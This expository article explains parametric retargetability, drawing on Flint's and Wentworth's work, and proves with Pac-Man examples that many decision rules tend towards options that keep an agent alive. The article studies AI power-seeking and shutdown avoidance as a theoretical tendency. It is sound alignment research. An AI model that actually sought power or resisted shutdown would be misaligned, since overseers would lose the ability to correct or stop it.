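# Parametric retargetability: a formal property of decision-making procedures and its link to power-seeking

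## The informal idea of a redirectable decision procedure

Parametric retargetability is a mathematical property of decision-making procedures. Roughly, a procedure has it when changing one of its inputs moves its choices from one set of outcomes to another. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, two computer scientists at Oregon State University, defined the property in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They wanted to know why an AI system might tend to keep itself running and gather power under most goals people could give it, and their answer emphasized how easily people can redirect the system.

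A route planner computes a route to whatever address the driver types into the destination field. If the driver types a different address, the same program, using the same map, computes a route to the new place, usually one that is just as good. A ball rolling into a valley also ends up somewhere predictable, but neither the ball nor the valley has anything like a destination field. To make the ball settle elsewhere, someone has to reshape the valley or carry the ball over the ridge.

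### Flint on optimizing systems

The example of the ball in the valley comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which gave "retargetability" the sense that Turner later borrowed. Flint calls a physical system an *optimizing system* when it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. The ball is an optimizing system because it still reaches the bottom of the valley after a nudge. Moving billiard balls are not, because shifting one of them changes where they all come to rest.

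One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the loop is running, the next steps bring it back and the program still ends at about 1.414. Flint uses the example to show robustness to this kind of disturbance, but the program can also be redirected by changing its target. Replacing the target 2 with 3 throughout, and changing nothing else, makes the loop converge on the square root of three.

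A system is retargetable, in Flint's sense, if a microscopic change can give it a different set of target configurations while leaving it an optimizing system. His standard example is a robot whose goal is to move a vase to a certain spot. Changing a few of its memory registers can make it move the vase somewhere else. No comparable change would redirect a ball rolling in a valley. A tree is an intermediate case. It grows reliably towards its full size, and one could in principle make it grow leaves of another shape, but only by editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

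A change counts as retargeting only if the system goes on optimizing afterwards. Most small changes to a robot's code break it, and Flint points out that adding a robot to the valley creates many new ways to wreck the system by flipping a single bit. Retargeting requires a rarer kind of change, one that preserves the robot's ability to overcome obstacles and changes only its target. For instance, flipping the sign on the right computation would make the robot push the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. Flint tentatively suggests that such changes point towards something like the concept of an agent. However, his definition does not require agency or many alternative targets, so a machine with a two-way switch would qualify.

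### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a practical use for the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, and interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network is computing by examining its internals. Wentworth suggested using very good interpretability tools to find the part of the network that looks for plans and point it at the right goal.

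The proposal assumes that the network develops an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends, and that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the network. The first assumption is a version of what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which different minds tend to arrive at similar concepts of the world. If both assumptions hold, the engineer locates the concept and the search process, then rewires the search to target the concept.

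If this worked, it would solve what alignment researchers call the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. The outer problem of choosing a good goal would remain. Wentworth said he would not trust the method with a superintelligence, since aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

Readers of the post disagreed about what "search" meant, and Wentworth answered them five days later in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He meant any process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well by that goal. Many readers had instead pictured a program that generates whole plans at random and throws out the bad ones. He explained "retargetable" with the example of a path-finding algorithm, which accepts any start and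 end point on the map. The range of goals need not be unlimited, and he noted that no efficient process could solve every problem one can state.

Wentworth also gave a reason to expect trained systems to contain a redirectable search process. A search process that accepts many targets can reuse itself on subproblems. For example, a path-finder looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle will look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, and it can do so by calling itself with a new end point. Wentworth argued that training favours compact solutions, and that one reusable search is more compact than a separate routine for each kind of problem. This is a plausibility argument, and he gave no example of a network in which anyone had found such a process.

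If the search keeps calling itself, its target changes all the time, from Seattle to Sacramento and back. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth clarified that to retarget such a search, one would want to fix only the outermost call's target and let the system keep setting its own subgoals.

The commenters raised harder objections. One thought that networks would probably not contain a retargetable search, because searching takes a lot of computation and training selects for rules of thumb that take little. Another brought up Stockfish, a chess program. Its search would run just as well on a new objective, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But Stockfish gets much of its speed from heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win, and from tables of solved endgames, and these would be of little or no use for collecting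 pawns. The target would be easy to change, but the program would be much worse at pursuing the new one.

Wentworth replied to worries of this kind that good heuristics usually depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, straight-line distance, measured by ignoring a maze's walls, helps with almost any pair of start and end points in many mazes. Similarly, someone short of time does well to check the calendar for a free slot first, whether they are planning a holiday or a shopping trip. Many heuristics are this general, but a chess endgame table is not. Neither side settled the empirical question of how closely a given system resembles the maze example or the chess program.

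Flint and Wentworth both describe a system with a small *target slot*, a register or input that one can change while leaving the rest of the system as it is. Both also require *competence at each target*. Flint's system must still be an optimizing system after the change, and Wentworth's search must return a plan that scores well on the new goal. Only Wentworth requires a *wide range of reachable targets*, because a search that could serve only two goals would not help with alignment. He also requires an *internal search*, whereas Flint looks at the behaviour of the whole system and does not require a search inside it. A thermostat has the first three properties, since it has a dial with a fair range of settings and reaches each of them, but nothing inside it searches for plans.

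### Utilities, rewards, policies and permutations

Formalizing this idea requires a few standard concepts, which Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The game has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. If he goes left, he meets the ghost, and if he goes right, he can reach either fruit.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose it gives 10 to death by ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. A player who maximizes this function goes left and dies.

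A *permutation* is a rearrangement. Swapping the numbers for the ghost and the cherry changes the utilities to 5, 10 and 0, and the same maximizing player now goes right and eats the cherry. Three different numbers can be assigned to three outcomes in six ways, so this utility function has six versions, counting the original.

A *Markov decision process* is a simple model of acting over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In Pac-Man, a state might consist of the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining pellets, and the actions are the directions the player can move.

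A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "at this junction, go right". A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, for example 1 for the state in which the player eats the cherry and 0 for all others. An *optimal* policy for a reward function collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

In reinforcement learning, engineers use reward to train a policy. Turner and Tadepalli warn against assuming that the trained policy then has reward as its goal. Reward changes the network during training, but that does not ensure that the finished network pursues reward in situations unlike those it trained on. They still refer to reward functions as goals, but call this usage somewhat loose.

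### Instrumental convergence and the assumption of optimality

Turner came to retargetability through a question about *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means, such as money and survival, are useful for most final goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. In the best-known version of the thesis, from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain instrumental aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the planet into computer hardware to do it. Other researchers, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, have replied that such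 fears project human drives onto machines that need not have any.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to address this dispute with a proof. The version published in 2021 shows that in many Markov decision processes where the agent can die or be switched off, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. This tendency comes from the structure of the environment, and the proof does not assume that the agent has human-like drives.

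But the theorem covers only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues chose these as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and said they expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. Finding an optimal policy is infeasible in most interesting environments, and Turner and Tadepalli motivate their own paper by noting that a trained agent need not be even approximately optimal. A sceptic could therefore accept the 2021 proof and still deny that it has any bearing on trained agents.

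Turner came to think that the argument depends on being able to redirect a player by changing his utility function, not on the player being optimal. A player who always picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility is as far from optimal as possible, but he can be redirected too. If the ghost has utility 0, the cherry 5 and the apple 10, he goes left to the ghost and dies. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry sends him right to the cherry, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple sends him right to the apple. As with the maximizer, more ways of rearranging the utilities send him towards the fruit than towards the ghost.

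Turner borrowed Flint's term "retargetability" but dropped the requirement that the change be physically small. He required only that one could redirect the procedure by changing a single parameter, which in his examples is usually a utility or reward function. He was also less optimistic than Wentworth, who a year later hoped to use the target slot to make a system safe. Turner worried that if most settings of the slot lead a system to seek power, a designer who is unsure of the right setting has many ways to go wrong.

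The robot and vase examples are too imprecise to support a theorem, though. A formal definition had to specify which parameter changes matter, how the choices must respond, and how many settings make up "most". It also had to cover procedures whose choices nobody can work out in advance. For example, no one can calculate what policy a large reinforcement learning run will produce for a given reward function, let alone for all of them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore wanted a condition on how a procedure's choices change when its parameter does, which would let them reason about most settings without computing the outcome of any.

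## The formal definition and its counting theorem

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision procedure only by how likely it is to bring about various outcomes. A *decision function* p gives the probability p(X | θ) that the procedure, run with parameter setting θ, brings about an outcome in the set X. The *targeting parameter* θ is the input that someone varies to redirect the procedure, and Θ is the set of all settings under consideration. This notation leaves out how the procedure works, so a calculation, a training run and a die roll can all have decision functions.

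In the Pac-Man example, the set A contains only death by ghost, and the set B contains the cherry and the apple. A setting θ *favours* B if p(B | θ) > p(A | θ), favours A if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), and is a tie if the two probabilities are equal.

### Six versions of one utility function

For a player who maximizes utility, the six versions of the utilities 10, 5 and 0 lead to these choices:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Player's choice | Set favoured |
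|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

Four versions favour B and two favour A. This holds for any three different numbers, since the highest is assigned to the ghost in two of the six arrangements.

One can reach the same answer without listing every version. The version 10, 5, 0 sends the player to the ghost. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives 5, 10, 0, and swapping it with the apple's gives 0, 5, 10. The player survives in both cases. The same swaps turn the other ghost version, 10, 0, 5, into two new survival versions, 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. So at least twice as many versions favour B as favour A.

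### Orbits and "most"

Definition 3.1 in the paper gives a name to the collection of all versions of a setting. If permutations of d items act on the settings, the *orbit* of θ is

Orbit(θ) = {φ·θ : φ is a permutation of d items},

where φ·θ is the setting that results from applying φ to θ. The orbit of 10, 5, 0 has six members. Orbits are smaller when some entries are equal. For example, 10, 0, 0 has three versions and 5, 5, 5 has only one.

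Sometimes Θ does not contain every version of a setting, perhaps because designers would never use some of them. The count then covers only the *orbit inside Θ*, meaning the members of the orbit that also belong to Θ.

Definition 3.2 makes "most" precise. Let f be a function that gives a real number f(A | θ) and a real number f(B | θ) for each setting. Usually these are the probabilities from before, but the definition does not require that. Given a setting θ, let F(A) be the set of settings in its orbit inside Θ that favour A, which here means that f gives A the higher number, and let F(B) be the set of those that favour B. For a number n ≥ 1, the procedure has an *orbit-level tendency* of strength n towards B if, for every θ in Θ,

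|F(B)| ≥ n · |F(A)|.

The vertical bars count the members of a set. In words, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli write this as f(B | θ) ≥ⁿ f(A | θ), with "most: Θ" below the inequality sign. The 2021 paper on optimal policies used the special case n = 1.

The inequality has to hold in each orbit separately. There are infinitely many utility functions over three outcomes, so saying that "most" of them have some property would normally require a probability distribution. An orbit has at most d! members (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d), so one can count them instead. This gives every orbit member in Θ equal weight, however likely anyone is to choose it.

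### Retargeting with one permutation

The simplest version of the property, Definition 3.3, assumes that Θ contains every permuted version of each of its settings. A function f is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θᴬ in Θ,

f(B | θᴬ) < f(A | θᴬ) implies f(A | φ·θᴬ) < f(B | φ·θᴬ).

In words, a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For the utility-maximizing player, swapping the ghost and the cherry does this, because whenever the ghost has the highest utility, the swap gives that utility to the cherry.

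Definition 3.3 requires a single permutation to work for all the settings. Suppose a machine has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and produces a fruit outcome at 1 and the ghost at every other position. For each of the five ghost positions, some permutation moves that position to 1. But no single permutation moves all five to 1, because a permutation never sends two positions to the same place, so the machine doesn't satisfy the definition. If the permutation could depend on the setting, the machine would count as retargetable from A to B even though five of its six settings lead to the ghost.

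The permutation can do anything to settings that already favour B. In the Pac-Man example, the ghost–cherry swap turns 5, 10, 0 into 10, 5, 0, so a player who would have survived dies. It also turns 5, 0, 10 into 0, 5, 10, and the player eats the apple either way. The maximizer is retargetable from A to B but not from B to A. Each orbit of three different utilities has four survival settings and only two ghost settings, so no permutation can send all the survival settings to the ghost.

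A simply retargetable function has an orbit-level tendency of strength 1 (Proposition 3.4 of the paper), meaning that each orbit has at least as many settings that favour B as favour A. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the same definitions using a choice between boxes A and B. He adds that even highly retargetable procedures will generally not choose box B at every setting.

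### Retargeting in n different ways

A strength of 1 is weaker than the two-to-one ratio in the Pac-Man table. Turner and his co-authors asked in 2021 whether several retargeting permutations would guarantee a larger share of settings for B. Definition 3.5 gives the conditions under which they do. It also drops the assumption that Θ contains every permuted version of its settings.

A function f is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if, for each θ in Θ, there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every setting θᴬ in θ's orbit inside Θ that favours A:

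1. f(A | φᵢ·θᴬ) < f(B | φᵢ·θᴬ) for every i.
2. φᵢ·θᴬ belongs to Θ for every i.
3. φᵢ·θᴬ ≠ φⱼ·θ′ whenever i ≠ j and θ′ is a setting in the same orbit inside Θ that favours A.

The inequality in condition 1 requires each permutation to redirect the procedure. This excludes procedures that ignore the parameter and always pick A, as well as permutations that change the setting without changing the choice. For example, exchanging the utilities of the cherry and the apple turns 10, 5, 0 into 10, 0, 5, but the player still dies.

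Condition 2 keeps the count from including settings outside Θ. Suppose the designer of a Pac-Man player will only ever use the settings 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5, so Θ contains only these two. Both favour the ghost. The player is the same maximizer as before, and swaps would still redirect it, but every swap that does so leads to a setting outside Θ. The maximizer is therefore not retargetable relative to this Θ.

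Condition 3 prevents double counting. If the ghost–cherry swap applied to one setting gave the same result as the ghost–apple swap applied to another, that result would be counted twice. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) restates this condition as requiring the permutations to have disjoint images. This requirement must be restricted to images of settings that favour A. If Θ contains whole orbits, every permutation maps each orbit onto itself, so two permutations could never have disjoint images on a whole orbit.

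The definition also lets the permutations differ between orbits, but within an orbit the same n permutations must work for every setting that favours A.

Simple retargetability is enough for the case n = 1. The single permutation meets the redirection requirement by assumption, and Θ contains the permuted settings because it is closed under permutation. The requirement that different permutations give different results holds trivially, since there is only one permutation.

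### The counting theorem

By Theorem 3.6, f has an orbit-level tendency of strength n towards B if it is n-fold retargetable from A to B. The proof generalizes the swaps in the Pac-Man example.

For any θ in Θ, let F(A) and F(B) again be the finite sets of settings in θ's orbit inside Θ that favour A and B, respectively. We must show that F(B) has at least n times as many members as F(A), which is immediate if F(A) is empty.

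Otherwise, the definition gives permutations φ₁, …, φₙ for this orbit. Let φ₁·F(A) be the set obtained by applying φ₁ to every member of F(A). Each member of this set is the result of applying two permutations to θ in turn, so it is still in θ's orbit. It lies in Θ by condition 2 and favours B by condition 1. So φ₁·F(A) is a subset of F(B), and the same holds for the other permutations.

Next, each φᵢ·F(A) has as many members as F(A). A permutation can be undone, so the map θ ↦ φᵢ·θ is *injective*, meaning it never sends two different settings to the same one.

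Finally, condition 3 ensures that φᵢ·F(A) and φⱼ·F(A) have no members in common when i ≠ j. So F(B) contains n sets that do not overlap, each the size of F(A), and

|F(B)| ≥ |φ₁·F(A)| + … + |φₙ·F(A)| = n · |F(A)|.

Since θ was arbitrary, this holds in every orbit, which is what the theorem claims.

In the Pac-Man table, F(A) consists of (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). The ghost–cherry swap sends them to the two cherry versions, and the ghost–apple swap sends them to the two apple versions. These four make up all of F(B), so the theorem's bound is exact here, though in general it is only a lower bound. Someone who noticed only the ghost–cherry swap could conclude that there are at least as many survival versions as death versions, but not that there are twice as many.

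The proof does not use the number of outcomes in A or B. Turner and Tadepalli note that A and B need not even be events in the sense of probability theory. The machine with the dial from 1 to 6 picks the ghost at five of its six positions, and one can show that it is 5-fold retargetable from B to A, although A has one outcome and B has two. So the theorem alone does not imply that retargetable procedures tend to choose larger sets of outcomes. That conclusion also requires showing that the procedure is retargetable from the smaller set to the larger one. When the procedure chooses by utility, one can show this by finding copies of A inside B. The two swaps do this by matching the ghost with each fruit.

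### From a ratio to a share of settings

If F(B) is at least n times as large as F(A), B should win or tie in at least n/(n+1) of the orbit. For n = 2 that is two thirds, which matches the four versions out of six. Lemma B.3 of the paper states that at least n/(n+1) of the settings in each orbit inside Θ satisfy the *weak* inequality f(B | θ′) ≥ f(A | θ′).

To see why, suppose an orbit inside Θ has a settings that favour A, b that favour B, and t ties, with b ≥ n·a. If a is zero, every setting satisfies the weak inequality. If it is not, the share of settings that violate it is

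a/(a + b + t) ≤ a/(a + b) ≤ a/(a + n·a) = 1/(n + 1).

The remaining share is therefore at least n/(n + 1).

The strict version of this bound can fail. Suppose the utilities are 10, 10 and 0, and the maximizer picks at random between equally good options. The orbit then contains three settings. If the ghost has utility 0, the player always survives. In the other two settings, the ghost ties with one of the fruits, so the player is equally likely to live or die. Only one setting in three strictly favours B, even though the maximizer is 2-fold retargetable. The lemma still holds because its weak inequality allows ties. Ties are also common for satisficers, which choose at random among all options they consider good enough.

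The definitions also do not depend on how strongly a setting favours one set over the other. Suppose a player always goes to the ghost when the ghost has the highest utility, and otherwise survives with probability 0.51. In the orbit of 10, 5, 0, four settings still favour B and two favour A, and both swaps redirect the player, so he is 2-fold retargetable. Although survival is more likely than death at most settings, the player's chance of dying at a setting picked at random is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.49)/6, or 66 per cent.

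One could repair this by requiring the permuted setting to favour B by at least as large a margin as the original setting favoured A. Then B would be at least as probable as A when averaged over each orbit, because a different margin in B's favour would cancel each margin in A's favour. The nearly indifferent player fails this stricter condition. A swap raises his survival probability from 0 to 0.51, so a margin of 1 for the ghost becomes a margin of only 0.02 for the fruit.

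The notation f(B | θ) ≥ⁿ f(A | θ) suggests an ordering, but orbit-level tendencies can run in a circle. Suppose a dial has three positions and a procedure chooses among the three outcomes with these probabilities:

| Position | Ghost | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The ghost is more likely than the cherry at two of the three positions, the cherry is more likely than the apple at two, and the apple is more likely than the ghost at two. Each comparison has strength 2. This is the pattern of Condorcet's paradox in voting, where majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so such results can't be chained freely. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of chaining. If B tends to beat A, and one quantity is at least f(B | θ) at every setting while another is at most f(A | θ) at every setting, then the first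 quantity tends to beat the second with the same strength.

### Checking four simple procedures

The paper illustrates the definition with four procedures for the Pac-Man choice, and three of them turn out to be retargetable.

The **maximizer** picks the outcome with the highest utility, breaking ties at random, and Θ contains every assignment of three real numbers to the outcomes. A setting favours A only when the ghost is strictly best. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's then makes that fruit strictly best. Both resulting settings favour B and are still in Θ. They can never coincide, even if they come from different original settings, because the cherry and the apple cannot both be strictly best. So the maximizer is 2-fold retargetable.

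Whether a maximizer is retargetable can depend on how he breaks ties. Suppose he goes to the ghost whenever it is at least as good as everything else. If all three utilities are 5, he dies, and permuting the utilities changes nothing, so he is not retargetable over the full set of utility functions. Turner and Tadepalli point out the same problem for a parameter made up entirely of zeros. In their analysis of reinforcement learning, they exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere, since an agent that gets no reward signal may just do whatever the training method makes it do by default. Similarly, if Θ contains only utility functions with three different values, the tie-breaking maximizer is 2-fold retargetable, like the other maximizer.

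The random chooser ignores the utilities and picks each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3, so it selects B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3 at every setting. Because no setting favours A, the conditions in the definition hold trivially for any n. A player who always chose the apple would satisfy them for the same reason. A procedure can therefore belong to the class even if no one can steer it.

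For the **numerical chooser**, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6 instead of a utility function. It picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, the reverse of the machine described earlier. All six numbers form a single orbit, since some permutation takes any of them to any other. Only 1 favours A. For k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, let φₖ be the permutation that exchanges 1 and k. It sends 1 to k, which belongs to Θ and favours B. The five permutations give five different numbers, so the procedure is 5-fold retargetable. It cannot be 6-fold retargetable, because only five numbers favour B. By Lemma B.3, at least 5/6 of the orbit favours B, and here the share is exactly 5/6. The factor of 5 comes from how the parameter determines the choice, not from the number of fruits.

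The **stubborn chooser** picks A whatever the parameter, so no permutation of the parameter can make it favour B. It fails the redirection requirement even for n = 1, so it is not retargetable from A to B.

### When two swaps give the same setting

The requirement that permuted settings be distinct was easy to check for the maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which two swaps each redirect the procedure every time, but the permuted settings are not distinct and the factor of 2 does not hold.

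The settings are the six ways to assign the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The procedure does not treat them as utilities. At three of the settings, f is 1 for A and 0 for B. At the other three, f is 0 for A and 2 for B. These values are not probabilities, but the definition only compares them with each other. The table lists the settings that favour A, with the numbers in the order ghost, cherry, apple, and what each swap turns them into:

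| Setting that favours A | After the ghost–cherry swap | After the ghost–apple swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |

Every swapped setting favours B, but this alone doesn't tell us how many different settings do. Each of the three settings on the left leads to two swapped settings, and these six entries contain only three different settings, each appearing twice. For example, the ghost–cherry swap takes 2, 3, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the ghost–apple swap takes 1, 2, 3 to the same setting.

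With three settings on each side, the true ratio is one to one. Either swap by itself makes the function simply retargetable, which guarantees a tendency of strength 1. Using both swaps doesn't strengthen this guarantee, because they send the three settings on the left to the same three settings. No other pair of permutations could make the function 2-fold retargetable, because Theorem 3.6 would then require at least six settings that favour B, and only three do.

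Checking that permuted settings never coincide can be hard for more complicated procedures, so Turner and Tadepalli prove a lemma giving other conditions that together guarantee it. They constructed the example to show that one of these conditions is necessary in general. In the Pac-Man case, this condition requires, among other things, that if a setting favours B, swapping the ghost and the apple does not lower the value that f gives to the cherry. The function in the example violates this because it gives the cherry 2 at 3, 2, 1, but 0 after the swap, at 1, 2, 3. A utility maximizer cannot behave like this, because if the cherry has the highest utility, it still does after the ghost and the apple exchange theirs.

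## Which decision rules satisfy the definition

A utility maximizer passes these checks because its choice depends only on each option's utility, not on which outcome the option leads to. Many other rules have the same property, including some designed to choose badly. Turner and Tadepalli prove one theorem that covers all of them, so there is no need to check the definition's conditions for each rule.

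### Outcome lotteries and copies of a set

Each of Pac-Man's options leads to one outcome for certain, but agents often have to choose between gambles. An *outcome lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent can bring about. With the outcomes in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the lottery (0, 0.3, 0.7) leads to the cherry with probability 0.3 and the apple with probability 0.7, while (1, 0, 0) always leads to the ghost. The *choice set* C contains all the lotteries the agent can choose from, and the option sets A and B are subsets of C.

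The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, the lottery (0, 0.3, 0.7) has an expected utility of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.5.

A permutation of the outcomes also rearranges lotteries. Swapping the ghost and the cherry turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), and (0, 0.3, 0.7) into (0.3, 0, 0.7). Write φ·X for the set that results from applying φ to every lottery in X. Then B contains *n copies* of A if there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ such that:

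1. Each φᵢ is an *involution*, meaning that applying it twice changes nothing.
2. Each φᵢ turns A into a part of B, written Bᵢ = φᵢ·A.
3. φⱼ·Bᵢ = Bᵢ whenever i ≠ j, so no permutation disturbs another one's copy.

In the Pac-Man example, B contains two copies of A, one for each of the familiar swaps, since neither swap moves the other's fruit.

The number of certain outcomes in B need not be a multiple of the number in A. If A has two certain outcomes and B has five others, one permutation can swap A's pair with the first pair in B, and another can swap it with the second pair. B then contains two copies of A, and the fifth outcome is not used. If B has 500 times as many certain outcomes as A, it contains 500 copies.

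Under the definition, a set can also contain any number of copies of itself, since the permutation that moves nothing counts as an involution. This is harmless because comparing a set with itself always gives a tie. Turner and Tadepalli could have required the copies to share no lotteries, but that would have excluded cases where they share a lottery that no permutation changes, such as an equal chance of every outcome.

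### Relabelling outcomes and utilities together

A decision rule is *invariant under joint permutation* if relabelling the outcomes and the utilities in the same way does not change the choice probabilities. Suppose a player goes to the ghost with probability 0.7 when the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and a third outcome 0. If his rule is invariant, he eats the cherry with probability 0.7 when the utilities of the ghost and the cherry are swapped. The stubborn chooser, who picks the ghost whatever the utilities, violates this condition.

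In symbols, let p(X | C, u) be the probability that the rule picks a lottery in X from the choice set C, given the utility function u. Invariance means that

p(φ·X | φ·C, φ·u) = p(X | C, u).

The relabelling also applies to the choice set C, so the two sides of the equation could have different choice sets. To rule this out, the theorem requires φᵢ·C = C for each permutation φᵢ that copies A into B. The permutations may shuffle the available options but not add or remove any. One can then omit C and write p(φᵢ·X | φᵢ·u) = p(X | u).

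The last ingredient is *monotonicity*: adding options to a set never lowers the probability of picking something from it. Every probability has this property.

Now suppose that a utility function u favours A, so p(A | u) > p(B | u). Applying φᵢ to the utilities gives

p(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u),

p(A | φᵢ·u) = p(Bᵢ | u) ≤ p(B | u).

The first line holds because Bᵢ is part of B and φᵢ turns A into Bᵢ. The second holds because an involution undoes itself, so φᵢ also turns Bᵢ back into A. After the permutation, B is at least as likely as A was before, and A is at most as likely as B was before. B is therefore more likely than A under the permuted utility function.

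The margin in B's favour is also at least as large as the original margin in A's favour, so invariant rules meet the stricter condition, which the nearly indifferent player failed to meet.

It remains to show that different permutations lead to different settings. Suppose instead that u and u′ both favour A, and that φᵢ·u and φⱼ·u′ are the same utility function v, with i ≠ j. Then

p(A | u) = p(Bᵢ | v) = p(Bᵢ | u′) ≤ p(B | u′) < p(A | u′).

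The second equality holds because φⱼ turns v back into u′ and leaves Bᵢ unchanged. This is why the definition of copies requires each permutation to leave the others' copies unchanged. Swapping u and u′ in the argument gives p(A | u′) < p(A | u), a contradiction. The parameter space contains every utility function, so it contains every permuted setting. The rule is therefore n-fold retargetable, and by the counting theorem it has an orbit-level tendency of strength n.

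### The theorem on expected utility

A decision rule is *EU-determined* if its choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities and the number of options. It can account for ties in expected utility, but not for which outcomes the options lead to.

Every EU-determined rule is invariant under joint permutation, because it depends only on expected utilities, and these stay the same when outcomes are relabelled in both the lotteries and the utilities. For example, the lottery (0.3, 0.7, 0) has an expected utility of 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Swapping the ghost and the cherry in both gives the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the utilities 5, 10 and 0, and the expected utility is again 3.5 + 3 = 6.5.

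Theorem A.13 of the paper follows. If B contains n copies of A, the copying permutations leave C unchanged, and p gives the probability with which an EU-determined rule picks from C, then

p(B | u) ≥ⁿ p(A | u) for most u,

where "most" has the orbit-level meaning defined earlier and u ranges over all utility functions.

The theorem does not require the rule to prefer higher expected utility to lower. An agent that always takes the second-best option qualifies, and so does one that picks the option whose expected utility is closest to 7, as long as it does not break ties by the options' names.

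### Six rules compared

Proposition A.11 applies the same reasoning to particular rules from economics, psychology and AI research. It covers maximizing (in two versions that treat ties differently), minimizing, and four rules that optimize less strictly:

- *Boltzmann choice* makes better options exponentially more likely. It picks an option with expected utility v with a probability proportional to e^(v/T), where the *temperature* T controls how random the choice is.
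- *Best of k* draws k options at random, with repetition allowed, and picks the best of them.
- *Satisficing*, an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, picks at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold t.
- *Quantilizing* starts from a base distribution, which assigns each option a probability in advance. It ranks the options by expected utility and draws from the top fraction q of that distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing. The proposition covers only the case where the base distribution is uniform.

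With utilities 10, 5 and 0, Boltzmann choice at temperature 1 gives weights of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each by their total, about 22,176, gives probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. When the ghost has utility 10, the player dies with probability 0.993. When it has utility 5, he survives with probability 0.993, and when it has utility 0, he almost always survives. Each case accounts for two of the six versions, so four versions favour B and two favour A, just as for a maximizer.

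At temperature 20, the best option has a probability of only about 0.42. The ghost is less likely than the two fruits together even when it has the highest utility, so all six versions favour B.

The other rules allow similar calculations. This table gives the ghost's probability according to whether its utility is the highest, the middle or the lowest of 10, 5 and 0:

| Rule | Highest | Middle | Lowest | Versions favouring B | Ties | Versions favouring A |
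|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimizing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann choice, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Best of 2 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing, t = 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizing, q = 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The three probabilities in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, because the player always picks exactly one of the three options and an invariant rule gives the ghost the same probability at each utility as it would give either fruit at that utility. So the ghost's average probability over the six versions is one third under every rule in the table. Choosing less strictly changes how dangerous each version is, but not the average.

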